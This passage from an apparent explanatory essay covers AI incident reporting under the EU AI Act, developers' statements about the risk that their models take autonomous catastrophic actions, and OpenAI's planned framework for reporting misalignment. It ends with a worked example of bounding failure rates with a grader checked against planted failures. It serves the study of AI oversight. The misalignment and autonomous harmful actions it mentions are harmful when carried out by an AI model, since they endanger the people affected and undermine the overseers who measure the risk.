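Signatories also agree to report serious incidents by set deadlines. After learning of their model's involvement, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

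Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the EU's AI Office sent on 24 August. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

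Developers can also report their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In the introduction to a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argues that its models from summer 2025 "do not pose a significant risk" of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. Readers can't compare such a statement with a count of later failures unless the developer also says what failure rate would be significant. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, evaluation and deployment, and said it was working on a framework (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

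### An example of a report

Suppose evaluators test 3 million independent conversations and find no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one in a million for the failures that their grading process can detect. The same process caught 80 of 100 planted failures, so its true catch rate is at least 72% with 95% confidence. Dividing the bound by 0.72 gives 1.4 in a million. Each of these two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. The evaluators could report:

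> Evaluators drew 3 million conversations at random from ordinary use in May. An automated grader flagged about 3,000, and human reviewers found no failures among them. The failure rate for such conversations is below 1.4 in a million, with at least 90% confidence, if the planted failures were as hard to detect as real ones. The evaluators consider this assumption the weakest part of the estimate. If the grader and reviewers catch only 10% of real failures, the bound is 10 in a million. The estimate does not cover agent runs, deliberate attacks or models with new tools. The developer will withdraw the estimate if the next million conversations produce five or more confirmed failures. At a rate of 1.4 in a million, the chance of that is less than 2%.
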